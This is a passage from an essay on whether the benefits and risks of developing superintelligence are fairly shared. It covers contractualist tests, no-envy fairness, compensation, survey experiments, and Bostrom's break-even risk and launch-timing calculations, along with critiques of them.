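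The rival baseline still matters to a company deciding what to do. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death each. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman because of the risk to that one person. Neither choice is to everyone's advantage, so the manager cannot use the mutual advantage test to decide. A company that is sure a reckless rival will otherwise win may see itself in a similar emergency. Competing might be the best available choice for the girl, though that would not make the race fair to her.

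The company's prediction also depends partly on its own behaviour. Bostrom and colleagues warn that racing developers may invest less in safety and become less willing to accept delays. A careful company that joins the race may therefore lead its rivals to take fewer precautions.

Another possible baseline is a world in which superintelligence arrives later and more safely. Someone who gains from AI compared with never having it can still lose compared with waiting. No arrival date would suit both an eight-year-old, who could wait twenty years for a safer system and still enjoy the benefits for most of her life, and a man of eighty-five, who would probably die before it arrived.

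According to Endörfer, the philosopher Yunmeng Cai holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower risk could achieve a similar benefit. By that standard, AI companies have to show both that the girl gains compared with a world without AI and that no safer way of developing AI would have brought similar benefits. The man of eighty-five could reply that a cure in twenty years is not a similar benefit to him, so the standard leaves some conflicts between old and young unresolved.

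### Which benefits count, and for whom

An AI company might say that the girl already gains a lot from technology. She has had vaccines, her village has electricity, and her parents own a phone. Inventors developed these things without asking her, and AI is the next product of the same system. If we count the benefits of modern life as a whole alongside the risks of AI, almost everyone alive gains overall.

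But she would keep the vaccines and the phone if nobody built superintelligence. Benefits she would have either way make no difference when we compare her prospects with and without it. The same is true of AI products that do not require taking further risks. If an existing model forecasts rain for her father's farm, those forecasts do not help justify building a much more powerful one.

Defenders of traffic can count the benefits of the whole system because people could not easily keep the ambulance and the school bus while banning everyone else from the roads. But people could keep vaccines while banning a dangerous kind of AI. A defender of innovation might answer that progress depends on a general freedom to invent without asking everyone's permission, and that exceptions would weaken that freedom. This is a fair concern about ordinary inventions, but an exception for technologies that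 could kill everyone would affect very few inventions.

The other difficulty is that the test requires everyone to expect a gain. A woman who will die next week gains nothing from superintelligence, and if it arrives tomorrow she may lose her last few days. A monk may have no use for anything AI could offer him. If one such person can block the project, the mutual advantage test creates the same stalemates Hansson wanted to avoid.

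Contractualists deal with this by considering typical positions in life, such as that of a poor villager or a seriously ill patient, and the reasons people in those positions normally have. The monk's unusual tastes then matter little. This makes the theory workable, but it no longer guarantees that every actual person expects to gain.

People also differ in how much risk they will accept for a given benefit. In *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), Scharding objects that some people could reasonably reject the limits on risk that existing contractualist approaches would set. Scharding proposes instead calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only limits below it. As a rough illustration, suppose that for the same benefits three people would accept a risk of death of at most 1%, 2% and 6%. The average is 3%, so a limit of 2.5% would be allowed. At that limit,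 two of the three would face more danger than they were willing to accept. Using an average takes account of cautious people, but it does not ensure that each of them can expect to gain, as the mutual advantage test requires.

### Compensation for people who are actually harmed

Endörfer takes a case from Rahul Kumar in which Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path and loses an arm when a piece of an aircraft falls on him. Most people would think that Jeb should receive a large sum, and Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why.

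Suppose that $500,000 would make up for Jeb's loss. One plan pays that amount to anyone who is injured. Another pays fifty cents in advance to each of the ten million people at risk and gives nothing more to the injured. Both plans cost about $5 million and are worth fifty cents to each person beforehand, so someone who judges only by expected value has no reason to prefer the first. If the advance payment were a dollar, that person would choose the second. Jeb would then lose his arm and receive only the dollar. Endörfer considers it callous to tell him that he is owed nothing else.

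Ex ante contractualists might reply that people have a duty to help Jeb anyway. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers his whole loss, ex post contractualists could permit air travel too, and the ex ante version would lose its main attraction, which is that it forbids less. But if the duty covers only emergency treatment, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be.

Another reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer thinks a larger advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion. He points out that contractualists cannot add up the costs to different people, and can only consider how much each person pays. But even if a hundred million travellers shared the bill, each would pay $1,000, which is not trivial. His argument works better with smaller sums, and many people would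 probably accept a few dollars for a one-in-a-million risk.

James treats compensation after an injury as a new question about what efforts people could reasonably expect from then on. But his remark concerns people who have already been wronged, and on the ex ante view the airlines did not wrong Jeb.

Endörfer concludes that contractualists should adopt the ex post version and allow risky practices as long as the victims receive enough compensation. He accepts that nothing can compensate a person for death. He would ban the flights if falling parts were certain to kill someone and the ban would impose no comparable burden on anyone. He would still allow ambulances to speed if they saved more people than they killed.

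The ex post version has a strange implication for AI. With ten million small, separate risks, someone will almost certainly be hurt. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone is a single shared risk, so if its probability is 5%, there is a 95% chance that nobody dies. Endörfer applies the strict rule only when someone is almost certain to be harmed, and allows that ex post contractualists may otherwise discount the harm by its probability. They might therefore ban flights that were sure to kill one farmer but still discount a 5% chance of killing eight billion people. Most people would think the second risk far worse, but ex post contractualists have trouble explaining why because they refuse to add up people's claims.

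The callousness objection has little force in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to help or be helped, but it would apply to a smaller disaster. If an AI company had given every villager a modest payment in advance, and its system then caused an epidemic that killed a tenth of them, the payment would hardly excuse the company from helping the survivors.

In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm argues that whether harm can be repaired limits which risks we may impose. Part of the proposal is that it is wrong to risk otherwise reparable harm on a scale that nobody could realistically repair. It would be odd to forbid that but permit a risk of extinction, which nobody could repair at all. Someone who accepts this limit would not think an expected net gain for everyone, however large, was enough to justify the risk.

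### A test that one dollar can pass

The mutual advantage test requires each person to gain but doesn't set a minimum amount. The driver in the van could pay each passenger $101 from the $500 bonus. Each passenger would be a dollar better off after allowing for the danger, the driver would be about $97 better off, and the trip would pass the test. If the bonus were $1 million, the driver could make the same payments and keep almost all of the money, and the trip would still pass.

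The test can also favour those who exploit poverty. If gains and losses are measured in dollars, the test has the same problem as the value of a statistical life, and a company can pass it more cheaply by endangering poor people.

Contractualists can demand more than a dollar. The passengers could reject the payments of $101 in favour of $1,000 each, which would cost a driver with a $1 million bonus very little. They could then ask for $10,000 on the same grounds, and it is unclear when the requests would become unreasonable. Hansson's requirement that the system be equitable might also exclude such an unequal split, but "equitable" alone does not specify how much the driver should pay.

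"Commensurate portion" could mean a portion large enough to make up for the girl's danger, or one that matches her share of the danger, which is the same as everyone else's. On the first reading, a company might be fair to her by providing good medical care and a modest income for her village. On the second, she would have a claim to as much as its founders. Bostrom and colleagues ask only for "a reasonable degree" of compensation or benefit sharing, which is closer to the first.

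## The view that risks and benefits must be divided fairly together

The speeding driver could keep almost all of a $1 million bonus and still pass the mutual advantage test by paying each passenger $101. But each passenger would much rather have the driver's package of risk and benefit. On a stricter view of fairness, everyone must gain, and people's packages must also compare fairly with one another.

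Fishburn and Sarin developed this view in *Fairness and Social Risk I* (1994) for decisions that bring a population both benefits and risks. They consider each person's benefit and risk together and judge the result by who would envy whom, and they do the same for groups whose members are all alike. Their sequel, *Fairness and Social Risk II* (1997), combines the benefits and risks within each group and measures envy between the groups.

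Group totals don't show how gains are divided within each group. Suppose a hundred people in one town receive $100 each from a project, while in a second town one person receives $10,000 and the other 99 receive nothing. The totals are equal, but 99 people in the second town would swap places with anyone in the first. A comparison between the United States and Malawi could mislead in the same way, since many Americans own no shares in AI companies.

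### The no-envy test

The no-envy test comes from the economics of dividing goods. According to *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson, 2007), the economist Jan Tinbergen discussed it in 1953 and Duncan Foley made it well known in 1967. To apply it to a risky project, let *b*ᵢ be the benefit that person *i* receives and *r*ᵢ the risk that person bears. The project passes if no person *i* prefers another person *j*'s package (*b*ⱼ, *r*ⱼ) to their own package (*b*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ).

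"Envy" is a technical term here. A passenger who would swap packages with the driver counts as envious even if the passenger feels no resentment.

Each person compares packages by their own preferences, so nobody has to put a price on a life or compare one person's happiness with another's. The test is also no easier to pass when the people in danger are poor. A farmer in Malawi might accept a small risk for $20 but would still prefer an investor's $1 million at the same risk.

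Now suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, so that *r* is the same for all, and that everyone prefers more benefit to less. If the farmer and the investor receive different benefits, the one who receives less prefers the other's package, because it offers more benefit at the same risk. So there is no envy only if everyone receives the same benefit, which in the van example is $250,000 each.

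Equal exposure to catastrophe therefore does not justify unequal gains. The founder of an AI company cannot justify a larger share of the gains by citing the risk of extinction, because a farmer faces the same risk.

Equal benefits need not be identical. If the gains from AI include both money and medical care, people could receive equal budgets and choose their own mix of the two. A retired teacher might spend most of her budget on treatment, while a young farmer might take nearly all of his in cash. Neither would want to swap, since each could have bought what the other chose.

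However, this test cannot replace the mutual advantage test. The pointless machine, which risks everyone's life for nothing, would pass this test because all the packages are equally bad. An AI project whose owners destroyed every dollar it earned would also pass.

### Whether shared danger creates a claim to equal shares

The no-envy test would require equal gains whatever the size of *r*, even if AI were perfectly safe and *r* were 0 for everyone. Yet few people think that everyone on Earth should receive an equal share of the royalties from a hit song. The test was designed for goods to which everyone has an equal right, and a song is not one of them. Anyone who applies the test to AI needs a reason to think that everyone has an equal right to the gains.

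The shared danger may be a reason to divide the gains equally. People who invest the same amount in a business normally expect the same return, and AI developers are risking everyone's life on their project. A farmer, for example, is then something like an investor who was never asked to invest.

A critic could reply that being endangered by a project is different from contributing to it. When a quarry owner uses explosives, the neighbours can demand precautions and compensation, but they do not become part-owners of the quarry. On this view, AI companies owe the farmer enough to make up for the danger, and the remaining gains belong to the people who did the work.

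The reply is weaker if the amount that compensates for the danger depends on what the farmer could have asked for. If the driver had needed the passengers' agreement, they would hardly have settled for $101 each out of $1 million. They might have got $250,000, or somewhat less if only this driver could have earned the bonus. The shared danger gives them a claim to much more than a dollar of net gain, though less clearly to an equal share.

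### When more danger comes with more pay

Unequal benefits can pass the no-envy test if the risks are unequal too. Suppose an oil company pays its surface crew $50,000 a year and its divers $90,000, and diving adds a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death. The crew would want at least $50,000 extra to dive, while the divers would do it for as little as $30,000 extra. The actual difference is $40,000, so neither group would want to swap jobs with the other.

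Shareholders do not receive larger gains in return for a larger chance of dying in an extinction. If one country were immune to an AI catastrophe, people elsewhere would need larger benefits to avoid envying its citizens. This fits the idea that being in danger strengthens a claim to the gains.

But a project can also pass for bad reasons. Suppose a poor town accepts a toxic waste dump in return for a school, because it prefers having both to having neither. A rich town already has good schools and does not want the dump at any likely price. Neither town would swap with the other, but only because the poor town had no school to begin with. In *Conflicting Views on Fair Siting*, Linnerooth-Bayer and Fitzgerald report that some people find such bargains attractive, while others see them as exploiting the poor. Holcombe, in *Absence of envy does not imply fairness*, objects more generally that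 the absence of envy concerns only the outcome. A reply, *On the fairness literature*, points out that economists have since found ways to resolve or accommodate several of the known problems.

The timing of the comparison also matters. If a lottery gave one person in a million $1 billion from the gains of AI and everyone else nothing, everyone would have the same package of risks and benefits before the draw, so nobody would envy anyone. After the draw, nearly everyone would rather be one of the eight thousand winners.

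*Fairness under Uncertainty* (Gajdos and Tallon, 2002) shows that avoiding envy after the event can conflict with giving people what they want beforehand. For example, a cautious person might trade part of an uncertain share in an AI boom for a guaranteed payment from a bolder person. Both would prefer this beforehand, but if the boom came, the cautious person would envy the bold one. Gajdos and Tallon prove that the two aims are compatible when individuals face risks but the total is certain, whereas with AI the total is very uncertain.

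### Work and talent as part of the package

Founders and engineers may say that their packages also include the long hours they worked and, for some, the secure jobs they gave up. Economists include work in the comparison by counting lost free time as part of each person's package. Under this approach, a farmer who would not do the founder's work for the founder's money has no complaint.

This view seems sensible, but it leads to a problem when people differ in talent. Suppose an engineer and a farmer each have one free day. The engineer would earn $1,000 by working on an AI system, and she would pay $800 to have the day off. The farmer would earn $100 by working on it, and he would pay $200 for a day off. The best plan is for the engineer to work and the farmer to rest, which leaves $1,000 to share.

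If the engineer gets less than $900, she would rather have the farmer's money and his day off. If she gets more than $600, the farmer would rather have her money, even though he would lose his day off. So at least one of them envies the other however they divide the $1,000, and both do if she gets $750. Thomson credits Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler with proving in 1974 that such cases exist.

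Hal Varian proposed counting the farmer's envy only if he would be willing to produce as much as the engineer did. Matching her output would take him ten days, which he values at $2,000, so he has no complaint even if she keeps the whole $1,000. Pazner objected that this lets talented people keep everything they gain from their talent. That may be fair if they acquired their skill through long training, but it is harder to defend if they were born with it. Luck also affects who makes a discovery. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention penicillin, which was discovered because of a stray Petri dish. Varian's method also requires knowing who produced what, and it would be very hard to separate one person's part in a large AI system from everyone else's.

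Other economists took the opposite approach and gave everyone an equal claim to the value of everyone's time. In the example, the two days are worth $1,100 in total, so each person has $550 to spend on goods and free time. The farmer buys his day off for $100 and keeps $450. The engineer cannot afford hers at $1,000, so she works. Few people would think it fair that she receives $550 for a day she would have paid $800 to have free.

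A reasonable answer probably lies between these two, but even a generous allowance for effort has limits. If a founder would have needed $10 million to make up for ten exhausting years, that would account for 1% of a $1 billion fortune.

### Accepting some envy for larger gains

Large rewards may also increase the total gains to be shared. Suppose that under equal shares of the gains from AI, developers would do less and each person would get $100. If shareholders could instead keep $10,000 each, the technology would improve and everyone else would get $150. Assuming the danger is the same, everyone is better off with the large rewards, but only the equal shares pass the no-envy test.

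Boiney's *When Efficient Is Insufficient* (1995) avoids this by measuring how much envy there is, not only whether there is any. A decision maker can then accept some envy if it increases overall utility, meaning the total satisfaction of people's preferences. Boiney would also allow some if the status quo already involves envy.

The result depends on how one measures envy. A simple method is to count the pairs of people in which one envies the other. If one person in a village of ten gets all the gains, there are nine such pairs. If that person shares the gains equally with four neighbours and the other five get nothing, there are twenty-five, so the village is less fair by this measure.

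Thomson describes another method, which measures how far the envied person's package would have to shrink before nobody preferred it. If both people face the same danger, a $10,000 gain would have to shrink to 1.5% of its size before a person who gained $150 stopped envying it, and a $1 million gain to 0.015%. This method reflects how extreme the inequality is, but someone still has to decide how much envy is too much.

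Boiney's allowance for existing envy makes sense when a decision maker has few options and none of them could remove the envy. Applied to AI, the allowance could excuse almost any inequality, because most people in Malawi would already swap places with a San Francisco investor.

### Shares in proportion and shares for the worst off

A proportional rule would give people benefits in proportion to the risk they bear, so that *b*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ is the same for everyone. With equal exposure, this again means equal benefits. The rule differs from the no-envy test when risks are unequal. Someone with twice the risk gets twice the benefit, regardless of how much they would have accepted for taking that risk, and a country immune to the catastrophe gets nothing. The rule does not set the size of the benefits, so with equal exposure, a dollar for everyone would satisfy it.

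Many people think rewards should instead be proportional to contributions. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) calls this principle equity and contrasts it with equality, which American liberals express more concern about than conservatives do. Under equity, founders and engineers could receive far more than the farmer, and exposure to the danger would not affect anyone's share.

A mixed version would count both the money and the lives that people stake. Suppose everyone, including a farmer who has invested nothing, has a 5% chance of dying, and an investor also has a 50% chance of losing $10,000. If a life counts for $1 million, the farmer's expected loss is $50,000 and the investor's is $55,000, so the investor should receive 10% more. An investor with a 50% chance of losing $1 billion would have an expected loss about ten thousand times the farmer's. Counting the farmer's life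 as a stake therefore greatly reduces the advantage of small investors but still gives very large investors enormous shares.

A different rule is to choose the arrangement in which the worst package is as good as possible. It follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. When everyone bears the same risk, the worst package is the one with the smallest gain. The table compares this rule with the mutual advantage and no-envy tests, assuming that the farmer counts the danger as a $50 loss.

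| Arrangement | Shareholder's gain | Farmer's gain | Farmer gains on balance | Passes the no-envy test | Best for the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $100 | $100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large rewards | $10,000 | $150 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Concentrated gains | $1 million | $60 | Yes | No | No |

The worst-off rule therefore allows shareholders to become much richer, but only as far as this helps the farmer. It is probably the easiest of these rules to defend, because it never makes everyone poorer for the sake of equality.

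On this view, an argument that incentives increase everyone's gains is also incomplete unless it counts their effect on everyone's risk. Large rewards may draw more companies into the race and lead them to take fewer precautions. If the rewards tripled the risk, the farmer would count the danger as a $150 loss and have a net gain of zero, compared with $50 under equal shares.

### How people judge risks and benefits in experiments

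Psychologists and economists have tested what people think is fair, though mostly with risks alone. In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, Attema, L’Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) describe a 1988 study in which Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin gave university students choices about miners trapped in two places. Rescuers could either save the fifty miners in one place, chosen at random, and lose the others, or attempt both rescues, with a 50% chance of losing everyone. Most students preferred to attempt both. In another scenario, most would rather expose ten rescuers to a 10% risk of death each than send one to certain death.

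Attema and colleagues ran an experiment with 101 business students and 45 health policy students and recent graduates in Rotterdam. The participants made choices about two groups of people and had no stake in the result. In one question, they could either let a coin toss decide which group would live for 30 years and which for 40, or always give the first group the longer lives. About 84% of participants mostly chose to give both groups the same chance.

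Participants were almost evenly split on whether the groups should share the same fate. About 53% of choices favoured one group living longer than the other over a gamble in which both would live long or both would die earlier. Ignacio Abásolo and Aki Tsuchiya found that people in a representative Spanish sample cared more about avoiding the gamble than about avoiding unequal lifespans. So there is good evidence that people like equal chances, but much less evidence that they like everyone to survive or die together, as in an AI catastrophe.

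People also seem to care more about equality in risk than in money. Cropper, Krupnick and Raich surveyed 913 Americans online for *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes* (2016). Respondents chose between two clean-up programmes for a state with two regions. One would leave the regions with cancer risks of 1 and 9 on the survey's scale, and the other would give both a risk of 5. If respondents chose the equal risks, the researchers raised that risk step by step until the respondents switched to the unequal programme.

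About 29% of respondents never switched away from the equal programme, even when it left neither region safer than the unequal one. Among the rest, the average respondent would accept 22% more overall risk to make the risk equal. The full sample would give up only about 5% of average income to make incomes equal. Answers about income closely followed politics. Among extremely liberal respondents, 88% agreed with taking $1,000 from each richer household and giving $1,000 to each poorer one, compared with 16% of extremely conservative respondents.

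These results suggest that many people judge danger and money by different standards, which fits the separate-questions view better than the package view. However, the survey asked about risk and income in different questions, so respondents never had to weigh one against the other.

Keller and Sarin (1995), in *Fair Processes for Societal Decisions Involving Distributional Inequalities*, asked participants to consider risks and benefits together. Participants chose a site for a hazardous facility from many options, which differed in the risks and benefits to two communities and in how much each community liked the site. Some participants acted alone as arbitrators, some negotiated in pairs on behalf of the communities, and others decided in groups of three as a jury. The arbitrators tended to balance the distribution of risks and benefits, while the pairs and juries gave more weight to what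 the communities preferred. In every role, psychology undergraduates paid more attention to risks and benefits than graduate business students did.

Such judgements are useful evidence about fairness, though they cannot settle what is fair. Attema and colleagues cite the economist James Konow's view that a theory meant to guide the distribution of goods must take account of the values people actually hold. If hardly anyone accepted a rule's implications, that would be a reason to re-examine it. But people's judgements also change with the wording, and a preference that does so is weak evidence for any principle. Makov, Newman and Zauberman (2018), in *Environmental Inequality and the Distribution of Necessary Evils*, found that people were less willing to correct an inequality by distributing harms than by distributing benefits, and that describing the harms as benefits made them favour equality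 more. *Biases in choices about fairness* reports that such choices show some of the same biases as people's choices about risks to themselves.

People may also agree on what is fair but choose differently. Bian and Keller (1999), in *Chinese and Americans Agree on What Is Fair*, asked Chinese students and junior professionals about health and safety decisions and compared their answers with those of Americans. The two groups had similar ideas of fairness, but the Americans generally chose the option they considered fair, while the Chinese respondents often did not. The middle-aged professionals differed from the Americans more than the students did. Someone could likewise think that AI's risks and benefits are divided unfairly but that developing it is still the best choice.

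## The view that the expected gains justify the risk

Some defenders of advanced AI expect its gains to be so large and widespread that nearly everyone it endangers would stand to benefit on balance. They therefore deny that developing it would sacrifice most people for the sake of a few. The village girl who has never heard of AI may never own shares in an AI company, but she could still be far better off if AI cured the diseases that would otherwise kill her. If so, AI might pass the mutual advantage test even though others gained much more than she did.

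### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a detailed case of this kind. He compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the one some critics make to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months. The operation might be fatal, but if it works, the patient gains many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. A superintelligence that shared human goals might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

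He starts with a simple sum. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he supposes, everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

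(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40,

which is true if *x* is below about 97%. This figure is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which a person's expected gain equals their expected loss.

The break-even risk falls if the gains are smaller. It would be 33% if AI added only 20 years to the average life. It also falls if people care less about years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses as a middle value, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about as much as 18, so the break-even risk is about 44%.

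People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Adjusting for this with a typical figure from health economics, but without discounting, lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. But AI might make life better as well as longer. If it added 20 years and made life twice as good, the break-even risk would rise from 33% to 67%.

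All these figures are far above 5%, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk. So on any of these assumptions, anyone sure to receive the benefits could expect to gain, at least compared with a world that never builds superintelligence.

Bostrom also compares launching now with launching later. If the risk is 20% today and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, waiting a year cuts the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die in the meantime, most of whom would have survived a launch. The two effects nearly cancel out, and in his basic model the best delay is about eight months. His more elaborate models often favour moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could backfire.

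### Who would receive the therapies

The calculation assigns 1,400 years of life to everyone who survives the launch. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than other people, and that participants in a successful launch might profit disproportionately. He leaves these questions outside the scope of his paper, but the girl's prospects depend on the answers.

Bostrom does not adjust his sum for unequal access, but it is easy to do. Let *a* be the probability that a person receives the therapies if the launch succeeds, and suppose that anyone who doesn't receive them still has 40 years left. Launching then raises that person's life expectancy if

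*x* < 1 − 40 / (1400*a* + 40(1 − *a*)).

The table gives the break-even risk for several values of *a*, along with the same calculation for discounted years and for a gain of only 20 years.

| Chance of receiving the therapies | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.08% | 0.05% |

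The first column of results favors Bostrom's side. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, a person needs only about a 1 in 650 chance of receiving the therapies to gain on balance. But this assumes that a year of life nine centuries from now is worth as much as next year. With discounting, the same person would need about a 7% chance, or about 11% if the therapies added only 20 years.

Late access weakens the case for accepting the risk less than no access does. If the therapies reached the girl's village 30 years late, and the yearly risk of death there stayed constant until then, as Bostrom's model assumes, about 47% of the villagers would live to receive them. Their break-even risk would be 94%, or about 13% with discounting. An expensive drug that eventually became cheap could therefore still leave most people better off, but one that companies or governments permanently withheld could not.

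The calculation also assumes that people who miss out on the therapies are no worse off than before. In a comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cousin_it objects that the powerful might align AI with themselves and dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death. Even a much milder loss would lower the break-even risk. If a person with a 1% chance of treatment would have 30 years left without it instead of 40, perhaps because they had lost their income, their break-even risk would fall from 25% to about 8%.

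It also matters whether people know in advance who will be treated. If a fair lottery chose one person in ten after the launch, everyone would have the same prospects beforehand and a break-even risk of 77%. But if everyone already knew which tenth would be treated, the other nine-tenths would lose from any risk. At a risk of 50%, average life expectancy would more than double, from 40 years to 88, but for nine people in ten it would fall from 40 to 20.

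### Whether the worse off have less to lose

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. They have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and the old and sick may die before a safer system is ready. Many theories of fairness give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks that applying this weighting to superintelligence would make the best launch date earlier still.

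For example, suppose a well-off teacher has 45 good years left and a labourer has 30 years that are half as good. If AI would give both of them 60 good years, the teacher's break-even risk is 25% and the labourer's is 75%. If the teacher is sure to receive the therapies but the labourer has only a 10% chance, the labourer's break-even risk falls to about 23%. This is slightly below the teacher's, because the labourer's smaller expected gain outweighs having less to lose.

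Poor access to treatment is also a reason to prefer a later launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a person certain of treatment does best with a delay of about eight months. Extending Bostrom's model in the same way as before gives a best delay of nearly three years for a person with a 10% chance of treatment, and about thirteen years for a person with a 1% chance. If poor people had much worse access than rich people, many poor people might want a later launch, contrary to Bostrom's general claim.

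Giving priority to the worse off could also count against a launch, because if the labourer's prospects got worse, that loss would deserve extra weight too. Having "less to lose" is also an uncomfortable reason to accept danger on someone's behalf, since it makes a person's life easier to risk because that life has already gone badly.

Some people think that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best launch date significantly later, because long lives would be less of a benefit and the young would lose the most in a catastrophe. He rejects the view because old age today usually brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one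 month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. If very old and ill people value their time so highly, it is hard to argue that years after seventy are worth little.

### Economic models with one person

Economists have asked similar questions using a representative person, an imaginary individual who stands for the whole population and earns the average income. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a world where income grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI makes it grow by 5% to 40% but might kill everyone. They calculate how much risk of immediate extinction the faster growth would justify.

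The acceptable risk of catastrophe depends almost entirely on how quickly extra money adds less to people's welfare as they get richer. Suppose AI makes income grow by 30% a year and people discount future welfare at 1% a year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, the representative person would accept a risk of up to 69%. With greater risk aversion, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the limit is about seven in a million. Welfare then has a ceiling, and someone who consumes a hundred times the bare minimum already has 99% of it. Even unlimited wealth could add very little, so this person would often prefer that nobody developed AI capable of replacing all human labour.

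Longer lives can change this result. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that explosive growth from AI is worth the risk of extinction only if each doubling of income keeps improving people's welfare by nearly as much as the last, or if people expect to live much longer. So in these models, too, medicine may do more than money to justify the risk, which makes it especially important who would get the medicine.

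In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) has since estimated how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that someone will build it. US agencies value an average American's life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's average annual income. The best amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk the spending can remove. Under Jones's central assumptions, it is 15.8% of national income a year for a decade. Across simulations with a range of assumptions, it averages more than 8%, even if future generations are given no weight. In some scenarios, where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount is zero.

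This is a strong argument for spending more on safety, and it does not depend on any view about fair shares. However, the model has only one person, who both pays for safety and benefits from AI, so it cannot settle whether the money should come from AI shareholders or from taxpayers who may get little from the technology.

A model built around a representative person cannot show unequal gains, because it averages them before comparing the options. Suppose AI raised the average income in a village of a hundred households from $1,000 to $10,000, but one household received all the extra money. The model's representative household would be ten times richer, even though the other 99 had faced the danger and gained nothing.

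Averages can also hide large gains. In Growiec and Prettner's more risk-averse case, a person who consumes twice the bare minimum has half the maximum possible welfare. If AI let that person consume a hundred times the minimum, their welfare would almost double. Faster growth could therefore be worth a substantial risk to a poor farmer even when it is nearly worthless to a representative person who is already rich, but only if the farmer received a good part of it.

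Growiec and Prettner know that distribution matters. They contrast a measure of social welfare that depends only on total consumption with one that depends only on the worst-off person, and warn that even an AI with broadly human goals could produce terrible outcomes for many people if it used the wrong measure. But their estimates of tolerable risk are still based on one individual. They also say that a few leaders of AI companies, who are probably less averse to risk than most people, might take the gamble for everyone.

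In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) divides the population into a typical household and the owners of AI. In one example, a sudden advance raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. A sufficiently cautious household might rationally block the advance to avoid this loss, even if a better outcome was more likely. If it could buy stakes in private AI companies, it would share in the gains and have no reason to object.

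Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper and says in a preface that the result about blocking AI is wrong as written. That result holds only if the risk of extinction is left out. The paper therefore doesn't estimate how much extinction risk a household should accept, but it shows how the answer to whether AI is worth having can change when a model has two groups instead of one.

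### What people want besides longer lives

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this limit "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions as the results of only one perspective. He also doubts that many people share the priorities behind Bostrom's calculation. If someone asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he thinks they would most likely be baffled rather than name a percentage. He thinks telling such people that they have misunderstood their own interests would be a kind of paternalism, which he does not want from someone proposing to risk their lives.

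On the forum, Jan Kulveit made a related objection to the surgery analogy. Kulveit argued that the calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world to continue, and some people's wish to live in a world they understand. Kulveit likened this to a planner deciding when to operate without consulting the patient.

A heart patient may accept a dangerous operation partly because their family will survive if it fails. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) similarly distinguishes one person's death from extinction. People who are not purely selfish can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, but not against a catastrophe that kills the children too.

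Bostrom replied that concern for family can favor either a later or an earlier launch. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might want an earlier one to save her. His reply is reasonable for living relatives, but it does not address the concern of people who want humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

Even moderate concern for future generations greatly changes the results. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic timing model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay increased from eight months to eleven years. By then the risk would be about 6%, and people alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Someone who cares mostly about themselves and their family could therefore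 accept a much longer delay without giving up most of the benefit.

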